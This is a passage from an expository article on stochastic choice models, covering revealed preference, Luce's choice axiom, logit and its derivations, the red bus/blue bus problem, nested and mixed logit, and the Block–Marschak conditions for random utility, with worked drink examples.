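# Stochastic choice models, and whether exact choice frequencies can be treated as data

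## Choice that varies, and how it is recorded

A stochastic choice model gives the probability that a person will choose each option in a set. Economists use such models to study markets, jobs and brands, and psychologists use related ones to study how people judge lights, sounds and weights. The models exist because two people offered the same options often choose differently, and so does one person offered the same options twice. They grew out of an older theory in which choice does not vary, and most of their vocabulary comes from it.

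### Choice without chance

The older, deterministic theory starts with a finite set of alternatives, say coffee, tea and juice. A menu is the subset of these alternatives that a person chooses from on one occasion. A choice function c assigns to each menu A the single alternative c(A) that the person takes from it.

This definition allows a person to behave oddly. She might choose coffee when coffee, tea and juice are all on offer, but switch to tea when the juice runs out. Economists exclude such behaviour with a condition called Sen's alpha, after the economist Amartya Sen. It requires that a person who chooses x from a large menu also chooses x from any smaller menu that still contains it. The drinker violates alpha because she chooses coffee from the full menu but not from the smaller menu of coffee and tea.

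If a choice function covers every menu and satisfies alpha, then the person behaves as if she had ranked all the alternatives and always took the highest one available. We can build this ranking by listing first whatever she chooses from the full set, then whatever she chooses from the rest, and so on until nothing is left. For any menu A, she chose the highest-ranked member of A from a set that contained all of A, so by alpha she also chooses it from A.

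In the revealed preference approach, the analyst infers a person's ranking from what she does, without ever asking what she prefers. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938 for consumers, who choose among all the bundles of goods they can afford. If the goods are divisible, there are infinitely many such bundles, so the budget is not a menu in the strict sense, but the same reasoning applies. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that if a consumer buys bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, then she never buys y when she could have afforded x.

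Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread. In week 1 a bag of apples costs $2 and a loaf costs $1, and she buys 5 bags and 2 loaves. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 bags and 5 loaves. In each week, the other week's bundle would have cost her only $9, for two items at $2 and five at $1. Her week 1 purchase therefore reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second, and her week 2 purchase reveals the opposite preference.

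Had she bought 2 bags and 8 loaves in week 1, there would be no conflict with her week 2 purchase. That bundle would have cost $18 at the second week's prices, so her failure to buy it then reveals nothing. The two budget lines cross, and the weak axiom fails only when each bundle lies within the other week's budget. (Longer records call for a stronger condition, the generalised axiom, which also catches contradictions that run through several purchases.)

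In the example, the shopper counts as inconsistent on the basis of one purchase per week. That is fair if she would have bought the same bundle every time she faced a given week's prices. But if she was wavering between two bundles she liked about equally, two purchases are weak evidence about her preferences.

To allow for indifference, economists replace the deterministic theory's choice function with a choice correspondence, which assigns to each menu the set of all alternatives that the person considers good enough to choose. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) point out in *Inferential Choice Theory* that nobody can observe this set directly. If a person is indifferent between x and y, her set contains both, but on any one occasion the analyst sees her choose only one. They cite a well-known graduate textbook that suggests thinking of the set as the alternatives one would see her choose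 if she faced the menu repeatedly. This raises the question of what people do when they face the same menu repeatedly.

### The same question, a different answer

An early and influential answer came from Mosteller and Nogee's *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), though the experiment was designed to measure how much money is worth to people. It relied on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently axiomatized. In this theory, a person assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers the gamble with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Moscati (2016), in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, traces the experiment to conversations that Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard, had with the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage.

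The subjects, ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, played from February to May 1949. The experimenters showed them a "hand" of five numbers, as in poker dice, and a prize. A subject could refuse the bet at no cost, or accept it and roll five dice. If the roll beat the hand, he won the prize; otherwise he lost five cents. Each subject had a dollar to play with and knew the odds. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955), which set out to improve on the design, reports that fourteen of the subjects finished.

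To turn these decisions into utilities, Mosteller and Nogee needed the prize at which a subject was indifferent between playing and not playing. They set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing five cents at −1. If a subject is indifferent to a bet that pays x with probability p and otherwise loses five cents, then p·u(x) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(x) = (1 − p)/p. For a hand that he beats one time in six, the prize that leaves him indifferent has a utility of 5. By finding this prize at different odds, they could plot a utility curve.

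Moscati notes that indifference is hard to observe, since a subject either takes a bet or turns it down, and it is unclear what behaviour would count as being indifferent. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed a solution from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who in the 1920s had studied how people compare things like the brightness of two lights. Thurstone held that these judgements fluctuate, so a person shown the same pair several times will sometimes rank one light higher and sometimes the other. He took the light that a person picks more than half the time as the brighter one for that person. Mosteller and Nogee offered each bet many times and counted a subject as indifferent when he accepted it half the time.

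The method works only if people sometimes reverse their choices. The subjects did, accepting bets with intermediate prizes only some of the time. Someone with a fixed ranking who could detect any difference in prize would refuse every bet below some prize and accept every bet above it, so the share of acceptances would jump from 0 to 1. One Harvard student behaved so erratically that the experimenters could not draw a curve for him. Mosteller and Nogee concluded that people are "not so consistent about preference and indifference as Von Neumann and Morgenstern postulated", though they still judged expected utility a reasonable approximation. Later experiments have found the same kind of reversal, and Tomasz Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) describes the share of reversals as substantial whether minutes or days separate the trials.

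Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out five ways a theorist can respond to reversals. One can treat the deterministic theory as a standard of good reasoning and attribute every departure to the subject's error. One can argue that the options were not really the same, since a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes are different things. One can read every reversal as a sign of indifference, although they expected that this would make people indifferent between nearly everything. A fourth response, Mosteller and Nogee's, is to define preference and indifference by how often a person chooses each option, while leaving the axioms unchanged.

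Davidson and Marschak built probabilities into the axioms themselves. They start from P(a,b), the probability that a subject who must choose between a and b takes a. Preference then comes in degrees. They call a stochastically preferred to b if P(a,b) lies strictly between ½ and 1, and they call the two stochastically indifferent if it equals ½. Where the deterministic theory starts from the fact that a person takes coffee over tea, theirs starts from the probability that she does, say 0.6.

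### The stochastic choice function

The modern theory extends this idea from pairs to menus of any size. A stochastic choice function gives, for every menu A and every alternative x, the choice probability ρ(x,A) that x is chosen from A. No probability is negative, the probabilities on each menu add up to 1, and an alternative not on the menu has probability 0. Here is a stochastic choice function for the three drinks.

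| Menu | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Coffee, juice | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| Tea, juice | – | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Coffee, tea, juice | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The deterministic choice function is the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1.

The numbers in the table can be read in two ways. Chambers and Echenique (2016) describe both in *Stochastic Choice*. In the first, ρ describes one person who is offered the same menu repeatedly, and 0.60 is the probability that she takes coffee on any given occasion. In the second, ρ describes a large population in which each person chooses once, and 0.60 is the fraction who take coffee. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) calls the first reading intrapersonal and the second interpersonal.

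Choices can vary across a population even if no individual chooses randomly. Suppose 60 people in a hundred always take coffee and the other 40 always take tea. If each person answers once, the record could equally have come from a hundred people who each choose coffee with probability 0.6. The analyst can tell the two cases apart only by asking the same people again. People with fixed tastes would repeat their answers, while each person who chooses randomly would switch with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, if the two answers were independent.

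Under the population reading, the people who face one menu generally differ from the people who face the next, so the analyst can combine the rows of the table only by assuming that the groups have the same mix of tastes. Chambers and Echenique give the example of an analyst who knows how many people bought Italian wine in one shop and how many bought French cheese in another, but not whether the same people bought both.

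Actual studies often fall between the readings. Each subject may answer only some of the questions, and may answer each one too few times to estimate that subject's own probabilities precisely. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of choices between pairs of options, calculates the share of times each subject chose a given option from a pair, then averages those shares over the subjects who faced that pair. The result describes a population, although it includes repeated answers from individuals.

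### A probability, a frequency and a choice

On either reading, it is easy to confuse three things. An observed choice is a single event, such as her taking coffee on Tuesday. The sample frequency of an alternative is its share of a finite number of observed choices, such as 0.6 for coffee if she took it in 12 of 20 choices. The choice probability ρ is the value that the sample frequency would approach if the observations went on forever.

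An analyst can calculate choice frequencies from the observed choices but cannot observe the choice probability itself. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare it to a coin's probability of landing heads, which nobody can observe however often they toss the coin. The sample frequency is an estimate of the choice probability, and it converges on that probability as the number of trials grows if the trials are independent and the probability stays the same throughout. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume both conditions when they work with real data.

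The field's terminology makes it easier to confuse observed choice frequencies with assumed probabilities. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) gives the same function two interpretations, an empirical one in the spirit of revealed preference and a theoretical one in which its values are the actual probabilities of choice. A reader who sees "ρ(coffee) = 0.6" in a paper may have to work out from context whether the 0.6 was measured or assumed.

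The gap between the two is large at the sample sizes that experimenters use. Twenty choices per pair is a realistic number: Balakrishnan and colleagues reanalyse several classic experiments, and in all of them the subjects chose from each pair 20 times. Suppose that a person's true probability of taking coffee over tea is 0.6, and that the 20 trials are independent. The number of coffees then follows a binomial distribution, with these results:

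- She takes coffee exactly 12 times, so that the sample frequency equals the true probability, in only 18% of such experiments.
- She takes coffee 9 times or fewer in 13% of them, which makes tea look like her favourite.
- She splits her choices 10–10 in another 12%.
- The number of coffees falls between 8 and 16, a range of frequencies from 0.4 to 0.8, in 96% of them.

The analyst knows the count but not the probability behind it. A count of 12 coffees in 20 trials has an 18% chance if the true probability is 0.6, but also a 12% chance if it is 0.5 and an 11% chance if it is 0.7. The data therefore barely distinguish a person who is indifferent from one who chooses coffee seven times in ten. An option with a true probability of 0.05 also goes unchosen in all 20 trials about 36% of the time, and an analyst who took the sample frequency at face value would conclude that the person never chooses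 it.

More trials reduce the error in the frequency, but slowly. With 20 trials, the typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11. To cut it to a tenth of that, the experimenter would have to ask one person the same question 2,000 times, and her tastes might shift in the meantime. Those trials would fill only one row of the table. With ten alternatives there are 1,013 menus that contain at least two of them, so even 20 trials on each would take more than 20,000 choices.

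The theory of stochastic choice starts from ρ, the complete table with every entry exact. No one has ever observed ρ.

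## Luce's choice axiom and the logit formula

In the table for coffee, tea and juice, the odds of choosing one drink over another are the same whether or not the third is on the menu. The odds of coffee against tea are 3 to 2 when those are the only two options (0.60 against 0.40) and still 3 to 2 when juice is added (0.50 against 0.33). Coffee against juice is 3 to 1 with or without tea, and tea against juice is 2 to 1 with or without coffee. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that choice probabilities in general have this property.

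### The axiom

Take a menu A and a smaller menu B inside it, and write ρ(B,A) for the probability that a choice from A lands somewhere in B. Luce's choice axiom, in the form given by Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, requires that for every alternative x in B

ρ(x,A) = ρ(B,A) × ρ(x,B).

So the chance of taking coffee from the full menu is the chance of taking either coffee or tea from that menu (5/6) times the chance of taking coffee when only those two are on offer (3/5). This gives 1/2, as in the table.

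The better-known version of the condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It requires the odds between two alternatives, ρ(x,A)/ρ(y,A), to be the same on every menu that contains both. If no probability is zero, the two versions are equivalent. Dividing the axiom for x by the axiom for y cancels the common factor ρ(B,A) and gives IIA. Conversely, IIA implies that moving from B to A multiplies the probability of everything in B by the same factor, and summing over B shows that this factor is ρ(B,A).

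Luce also assumed positivity, meaning that every alternative on a menu has a probability above zero. With positivity and IIA we can replace the whole table by one positive number per alternative:

1. Let X be the set of all the alternatives, and give each alternative the weight w(x) = ρ(x,X), its probability on the largest menu. Positivity makes every weight greater than zero, so every ratio of weights is defined.
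2. Take any menu A. By IIA, the odds between two of its members are the same on A as on X, so ρ(x,A)/ρ(y,A) = w(x)/w(y).
3. The probabilities on A are therefore proportional to the weights. Since they must add up to 1, ρ(x,A) = w(x) / Σw(y), where the sum runs over everything in A.

This is the Luce rule. The converse also holds, because under the rule the odds between x and y are w(x)/w(y) whatever else is on the menu. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so we can multiply them all by 6 and give coffee, tea and juice the weights 3, 2 and 1. Their choice probabilities are then 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 on the full menu, and removing juice changes those of coffee and tea to 3/5 and 2/5.

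With ten alternatives, an unrestricted stochastic choice function has 4,097 free parameters across its 1,013 menus. The Luce rule reduces these to nine, because its ten weights are determined only up to a common multiple.

An analyst who has seen only some of the menus can still check whether any weights fit. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* gives the exact condition: for every cycle of choices, such as coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, the product of the probabilities must equal the product for the reverse cycle. For these three drinks, both products are 0.1. Because the products must be exactly equal, frequencies from 20 choices per pair will usually violate the condition even if the person follows Luce's rule perfectly.

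### What happens without positivity

Positivity is a strong assumption because it gives every option on the menu some chance of being chosen, even one that is worse than another in every respect. Without assuming positivity, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that a person satisfies the choice axiom exactly when she behaves as if she chose in two stages. She first finds the best alternatives on the menu according to a fixed ranking that allows ties. If several tie for best, she picks among them with probabilities proportional to fixed weights.

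A person who ranks coffee and tea equal first might therefore choose coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, and never choose juice when either is available. Her acceptable alternatives, the choice correspondence in deterministic theory, are those she chooses with positive probability. Luce wrote in 1977 that the axiom's greatest strength was perhaps as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". The theorem supports this view, since it shows that the axiom combines ordinary rational choice with a consistent way of breaking ties.

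Data can do little to settle whether positivity holds, because observation cannot distinguish a zero probability from a small positive one. The economist Daniel McFadden pointed this out in the 1970s, as Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) recall in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*. A theorist who knows ρ exactly can tell whether a probability is zero, and this determines which of the two theorems applies.

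### Choice as conditional probability

The choice axiom can be rearranged as ρ(x,B) = ρ(x,A)/ρ(B,A), which has the same form as the rule for conditional probability. If a fair die shows an even number, the chance that it shows a two is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Likewise, the probability of choosing coffee from the small menu equals the probability of choosing it from the large menu, given that the item chosen is also on the small menu.

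Luce noticed this link to Alfréd Rényi's 1955 theory of conditional probability. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, extend the equivalence to infinite menus and use it to organise the subject. Their building block is a chooser who always takes the same option from a given menu and obeys the conditional rule. For her, the rule reduces to Sen's alpha, which requires that if her choice from a large menu is still available on a smaller menu drawn from it, she chooses it again. They then mix such choosers in various proportions, and a mixture satisfies IIA if it meets one further requirement, conditional consistency.

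Suppose everyone in the drinks example has a fixed ranking, and one person in six takes juice from the full menu. If juice is removed, these people must switch to coffee or tea. For coffee's share to reach 3/5, exactly 60% of them must switch to coffee and 40% to tea, the same split as among everyone else. IIA therefore amounts to assuming that people whose favourite is removed spread over the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares. Without conditional consistency, the juice drinkers could all switch to tea.

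### From random utility to logit

Since the weights are positive, we can write each one as an exponential, w(x) = exp(u(x)), and call u(x) the utility of x. The Luce rule becomes

ρ(x,A) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)),

which economists call the logit formula, or multinomial logit when the menu has more than two options. So far this only changes the notation. Economists took up the formula because they could derive it from a story about utility.

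In the random utility model, a person's utility from x on a given occasion is u(x) + ε(x), and she chooses the alternative with the highest total. Kenneth Train's textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), describes u(x) as known to the researcher up to some parameters and ε(x) as a term the researcher treats as random. So ε(x) may represent a passing mood, or lasting tastes that the researcher has no data on.

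Suppose the shocks are independent of each other and all follow the standard extreme-value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that a shock is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). Its density is e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)). The logit formula then follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the shock to x happens to equal t. Then x beats a rival y if the shock to y is below t + u(x) − u(y), which has probability exp(−e^(−t) · e^(u(y)−u(x))).
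2. Because the shocks are independent, the chance that x beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Multiplying by the density of t gives e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t) · S), where S is the sum of e^(u(y)−u(x)) over the whole menu, x included.
3. To allow for every value of t, integrate. Substituting z = e^(−t) turns the integral into that of e^(−zS) over z from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/S.
4. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by e^(u(x)) gives exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)).

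The psychologists Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found this derivation but did not publish it, and Luce and Patrick Suppes reported it in 1965. In 1974 McFadden proved the converse, that among models with independent shocks from a common distribution, only those with extreme-value shocks yield the logit formula. This explanation of logit therefore looks rather special, because it requires one particular distribution. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, observe that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the shocks should follow that distribution.

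### The noise parameter and the value of a menu

We can make the shocks larger or smaller by multiplying them all by a positive number λ, the noise parameter. The same derivation then gives

ρ(x,A) = exp(u(x)/λ) / Σ exp(u(y)/λ).

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the utilities of coffee, tea and juice are log 3, log 2 and log 1, or about 1.10, 0.69 and 0. If we hold these utilities fixed and vary the noise, the probabilities on the full menu change as follows.

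| Noise λ | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

As λ falls towards zero, the probability that the person takes the best alternative approaches 1, as in the deterministic theory. As λ grows, the utilities matter less, and the probability that she takes each of the three drinks approaches a third. Positivity holds for any λ above zero. In the first row, juice has a probability of about 2 in 100,000, although an experimenter would probably never see anyone choose it.

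Only the ratio u/λ enters the formula. Doubling both the utilities and the noise parameter λ leaves every choice probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the utilities. Even an analyst who knew ρ exactly for every menu could not tell whether a person has strong preferences and noisy choices or weak preferences and precise ones. Analysts usually deal with this identification problem by setting λ to 1.

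The extreme-value derivation also gives a value for the whole menu. The highest total utility on the menu is below t when every alternative's total is below t, so we can multiply those probabilities to find its distribution. The result is a Gumbel distribution shifted by λ log Σ exp(u(y)/λ), which is called the log-sum. The person's average utility from the menu is the log-sum plus about 0.577λ. Bierlaire drops this constant in the lecture slides *Nested logit* because it does not depend on the menu.

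With λ = 1, the log-sum is 1.10 for coffee alone, 1.61 for coffee and tea, and 1.79 for coffee, tea and juice. Juice adds 0.18 although it is the worst of the three, because its shock sometimes makes it the best. The log-sum rises with every addition to the menu. Fudenberg and colleagues note that random utility models all imply that a longer menu never makes anyone worse off, and that this seems counterintuitive in some situations.

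### Other routes to the same formula

Shocks to utility are one source of the logit formula. Fudenberg and colleagues study a person whose utility does not fluctuate at all. She chooses the probabilities themselves, and precision costs her something. Formally, she picks the probabilities p(x) on a menu to maximise

Σ p(x)u(x) − λ Σ p(x) log p(x).

The second sum is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The sum is lowest when all the options are equally likely and highest when one of them is certain, so the penalty is largest for a person who always chooses coffee. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one option to another must leave the total unchanged, which means that u(x) − λ log p(x) is the same for every x on the menu. Rearranging gives p(x) proportional to exp(u(x)/λ), which is the logit formula again.

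Her maximum is the log-sum. In the drinks example with λ = 1, always taking coffee gives her 1.10. Mixing in the proportions 3 to 2 to 1 lowers her average utility to 0.78 but adds 1.01 from the entropy term, for a total of 1.79. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove a counterpart to McFadden's converse, that within their family of cost functions only the entropy cost leads to logit. Other costs lead to other choice rules, which satisfy IIA only after the probabilities are rescaled.

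The cost may represent the effort of carrying out a decision without slips or of paying attention, or it may reflect a liking for randomising. Fudenberg and colleagues show that someone who is unsure of her own tastes and wants to guard against the worst case would mix her choices in this way.

In Matějka and McKay's model the person does not know what the options are worth, and finding out costs her something. She can investigate as much as she likes and in any way she likes, but she pays in proportion to how much uncertainty she removes. They motivate this cost by imagining that she asks a series of yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each. Once she has stopped asking, she takes the option that looks best. If v(x) is the true payoff of option x, her best strategy is to choose it with probability

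P⁰(x) exp(v(x)/λ) / Σ P⁰(y) exp(v(y)/λ),

where λ is now the price of information and P⁰(x) is the overall probability of choosing x, averaged over everything she thinks might be true. If the options look alike to her before she starts, the P⁰ terms are equal and cancel, which leaves the plain logit formula. If one looked promising from the start, she is more likely to take it even when its true payoff is low.

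All of these people could produce the same probabilities for coffee, tea and juice, but the explanation for why a sixth of the choices go to juice differs. In the shock story, juice was the best drink on those occasions. For the person who must spend effort on precision or information, some of these choices are mistakes that would have taken too much effort to avoid. Someone who likes to randomise wanted the mixture. Even if a logit model fits the data perfectly, the fit doesn't show which explanation is right, and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that analysts can use the formula, or misuse it, without any theory of choice behind it.

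The explanations can lead to different predictions when the menu changes. Matějka and McKay describe a person with a safe option worth ½ and a risky one worth 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If state 1 is likely enough, she does not investigate and always takes the safe option. If the menu gains a third option that pays a large sum in state 1 and loses the same sum in state 2, it becomes worthwhile for her to find out which state she is in. When she learns that it is state 2, she takes the risky option she had never taken before. Adding an option has raised the probability of choosing an existing one from zero, which random shocks to utility can never do.

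### The red bus and the blue bus

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book and raised an objection that the field still uses to test new models. In its usual form, a commuter is indifferent between a train and a red bus, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which she does not care about. She is indifferent between any two of the three options, so the odds are 1 to 1 for every pair, and IIA forces a probability of 1/3 for each. But adding a bus that differs only in colour should not make her take the train less often, so the sensible prediction is 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus.

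If the blue bus is removed, starting from the sensible probabilities, its passengers should all switch to the red bus. IIA instead spreads them in proportion to the remaining shares, 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for the red bus, so two-thirds of them switch to the train. The error comes from assuming that the utility shocks are independent, when a commuter who is in the mood for the red bus on a given day is equally in the mood for the blue one. The log-sum has the same defect, since at λ = 1 adding the blue bus raises the value of the menu by log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41, although it offers her nothing new.

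Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version in which the ranking of bus and train reverses. A commuter offered the train and any one of three buses takes the bus 60% of the time. Offered all four, she takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%, so the train becomes the most popular choice. Luce's rule, applied to the pairwise frequencies, would give the train only 2/11, about 18%.

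To merge the two buses into one alternative before applying the rule, the analyst must know that they are duplicates, and Gul and colleagues argue that this depends on the chooser. Someone who cares about colour does not see two identical buses, and an analyst can learn this only from her choices. Similarity also comes in degrees. In another of their examples, one airline flies to two destinations, and two smaller airlines each fly to a different one of them. A traveller who likes both destinations equally and does not care about the airline chooses the large one 3/4 of the time against either small one. The Luce rule then predicts 3/5 when all three are available. The sensible answer is 1/2, because the two small airlines together offer everything that the large one does. Merging any two of the airlines into one option would not solve this case.

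Their own solution, the attribute rule, applies Luce's formula to attributes that options can share, such as "bus" or "a flight to the first city". The person first picks an attribute with probability proportional to its weight, and then picks among the options that have it. With a weight of 3 for buses and 2 for the train, the rule reproduces the 60%, 40% and 20% of the three-bus example.

Matějka and McKay's model avoids this problem because a person who knows in advance that two options have the same payoff treats them as one, even if she does not know what that payoff is. The same mechanism can therefore produce both the formula Debreu attacked and the behaviour he thought sensible, depending on what she knows beforehand.

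Economists tolerate IIA in many applications because it is useful. Under IIA, adding an option to a menu rescales the probabilities of the old ones by a common factor. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, explains that if utility depends on measurable characteristics such as price, an analyst can therefore estimate their effects from existing goods and predict the share of a good that nobody has sold yet. The prediction fails when the new good closely resembles an old one.

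### Nested and mixed logit

Nested logit keeps the formula but uses it twice. The analyst sorts the alternatives into groups of similar ones, called nests, with each alternative in exactly one nest. The person chooses among the nests with an outer noise λ, and within a nest with an inner noise τ that is no larger than λ. The value of a nest is its log-sum, I = τ log Σ exp(u(y)/τ), summed over its members. The probability of choosing x is then

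[exp(I/λ) / the sum of exp(I/λ) over all nests] × [exp(u(x)/τ) / the sum of exp(u(y)/τ) over the nest of x].

Let the train and both buses each have utility zero, with the buses in one nest and the train in another. The value of the bus nest is τ log 2, so the probability of the train is 1/(1 + 2^(τ/λ)). Bierlaire obtains the same expression for a car and two buses.

With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the model reduces to ordinary logit and the train gets 1/3. With τ = 0.5, the train gets about 0.41 and each bus about 0.29. As τ goes to zero, the train's share rises to 1/2 and each bus's falls to 1/4, which is the answer Debreu wanted. The shocks to the two buses have a correlation of 1 − (τ/λ)², or 0.75 when τ is half of λ. The ratio τ/λ measures how different the members of a nest are, and EPFL's *Nested logit models*, an earlier version of Bierlaire's slides, stresses that the analyst has to estimate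 it from data. IIA still holds between two options in the same nest. The analyst also chooses the nests, and a poor grouping puts the wrong similarities into every forecast.

Mixed logit drops the assumption that everyone has the same utilities. Each person follows the logit formula with her own tastes β, and the tastes vary across the population with some density f(β). The probability for the population is an average of logit formulas:

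ρ(x,A) = ∫ [exp(u_β(x)) / Σ exp(u_β(y))] f(β) dβ.

Average choice frequencies can violate IIA even when every individual satisfies it. Suppose half the commuters are train fans, for whom the train is worth 1.8 more than any bus, and the other half are bus fans, for whom it is worth 1.8 less. Offered the train and the red bus, the population splits evenly. Adding the blue bus lowers the train's share from 86% to 75% among train fans and from 14% to 8% among bus fans, for an average of 41%. Raising the 1.8 moves the train's share towards 1/2, because the blue bus then takes passengers almost entirely from the red one. In mixed logit, unlike in Matějka and McKay's model, adding an option to the menu never raises the probability of an existing one. Indiana University's lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* call this property regularity.

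Nested logit with an inner noise of 0.5 also gave 41%. The two models agree on the other menus too, since both split every pair evenly, so to two decimal places they produce the same stochastic choice function. In nested logit, all the commuters are alike and their moods favour both buses or neither, while in the other model two groups have lasting and opposite tastes. An analyst who knew every choice probability for the population could not tell which model was true. As with the coffee and tea drinkers earlier, the analyst would have to ask the same people twice. Half the commuters would change their answer between the train and the red bus if moods are drawn afresh each time, but only 24% would if tastes are fixed.

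## Random utility in general and the conditions it puts on choice probabilities

Logit, nested logit and mixed logit each assume a particular distribution for the random part of utility. The general random utility model allows any distribution. It fits many more stochastic choice functions than logit does, but not all of them, and theorists have worked out exactly which ones it excludes.

### A distribution over rankings

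What a person chooses from a menu depends only on how her utilities rank the alternatives. Drawing a utility function at random therefore gives the same choice probabilities as drawing a ranking at random, as Saito (2019) shows in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. There are six rankings of coffee, tea and juice, 24 of four alternatives, and 3,628,800 of ten. A random utility model gives each ranking a probability, and ρ(x,A), the probability of choosing x from menu A, is the total probability of the rankings that place x above everything else in A. Ties in utility must have probability zero, since otherwise the choice probabilities for some pair would not add up to 1.

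Random utility restricts choice probabilities only because the distribution over rankings must be the same for every menu. If the distribution could change with the menu, we could take each option x in a menu A, pick a ranking that puts x first, and give that ranking probability ρ(x,A). This would reproduce any stochastic choice function, so no observation could contradict the model. For a population, the requirement means that groups facing different menus have the same mix of tastes. For one person, it means that the menu does not affect her tastes.

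Random utility implies regularity. If a ranking puts x first on a large menu, it also puts x first on any smaller menu drawn from it that contains x. The probability of choosing x therefore cannot be higher on the large menu than on the smaller one.

### Recovering the rankings

With three alternatives, we can work out the probability of each ranking from ρ. Luce's rule is a special case of random utility, so the table for coffee, tea and juice, built from the weights 3, 2 and 1, must come from some distribution over the six rankings. When only tea and juice are on offer, two-thirds of people take tea. When coffee is added, only one-third do. The third who switch to coffee must rank coffee first, tea second and juice last. The same subtraction gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

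| Ranking | Subtraction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | Tea without coffee, minus tea with it: 2/3 − 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | Juice without coffee, minus juice with it: 1/3 − 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | Coffee without tea, minus coffee with it: 3/4 − 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tea, juice, coffee | Juice without tea, minus juice with it: 1/4 − 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | Coffee without juice, minus coffee with it: 3/5 − 1/2 | 1/10 |
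| Juice, tea, coffee | Tea without juice, minus tea with it: 2/5 − 1/3 | 1/15 |

The six probabilities add up to 1. The method does not depend on Luce's rule. For any three alternatives, regularity guarantees that none of the six differences is negative, and they then form the only distribution over rankings that produces the table. So with three alternatives, regularity is all that random utility requires.

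### The Block–Marschak inequalities

With four alternatives, regularity is no longer enough to guarantee that a random utility model fits. Suppose a population splits evenly when offered any two or any three of coffee, tea, juice and water, but when offered all four, 10% take coffee and 30% take each of the others. Adding a drink never raises the share of another, so regularity holds, but no random utility model produces these shares.

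No distribution over rankings can produce these numbers. Half the population prefers coffee to tea. Adding juice lowers coffee's share from 1/2 to 1/3, so a sixth of the population prefers coffee to tea but juice to coffee. By the same reasoning, adding water as well can lower coffee's share by at most another sixth. With all four drinks on the menu, the share must therefore be at least 1/6, or about 17%, but it is only 10%.

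In symbols, the numbers violate the condition

ρ(c,{c,t}) − ρ(c,{c,t,j}) − ρ(c,{c,t,w}) + ρ(c,{c,t,j,w}) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers both juice and water to coffee, and coffee to tea. We start with everyone who prefers coffee to tea, then subtract those who also prefer coffee to juice and those who also prefer coffee to water. People who prefer coffee to both have been subtracted twice, so we add them back once. In the example the result is 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/10 = −1/15, which is impossible because a probability cannot be negative.

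H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak gave the general version in 1960. For a menu D and an alternative x on it, the Block–Marschak sum is

K(x,D) = Σ (−1)^(|E|−|D|) ρ(x,E),

where the sum runs over every menu E that contains all of D, and |E| is the number of alternatives in E. Under random utility, K(x,D) is the probability that x is the best alternative in D while everything outside D ranks above x. It therefore cannot be negative. With ten alternatives there are 5,120 of these inequalities.

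In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the harder converse, that if none of the sums is negative, some distribution over rankings produces ρ. Economists seem to have missed this result for a while. Saito notes that Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik obtained it in 1986 without knowing of Falmagne's proof.

One way to see why the converse holds is to think of probability as flowing through a network, an approach that *Random ordering models and flow polytopes* credits to Samuel Fiorini. It goes as follows:

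1. Each node of the network is a set of alternatives that remain after the best ones have gone. A ranking is a path from the full set to the empty set. The ranking "coffee, tea, juice" runs from all three drinks to tea and juice, then to juice alone, then to nothing.
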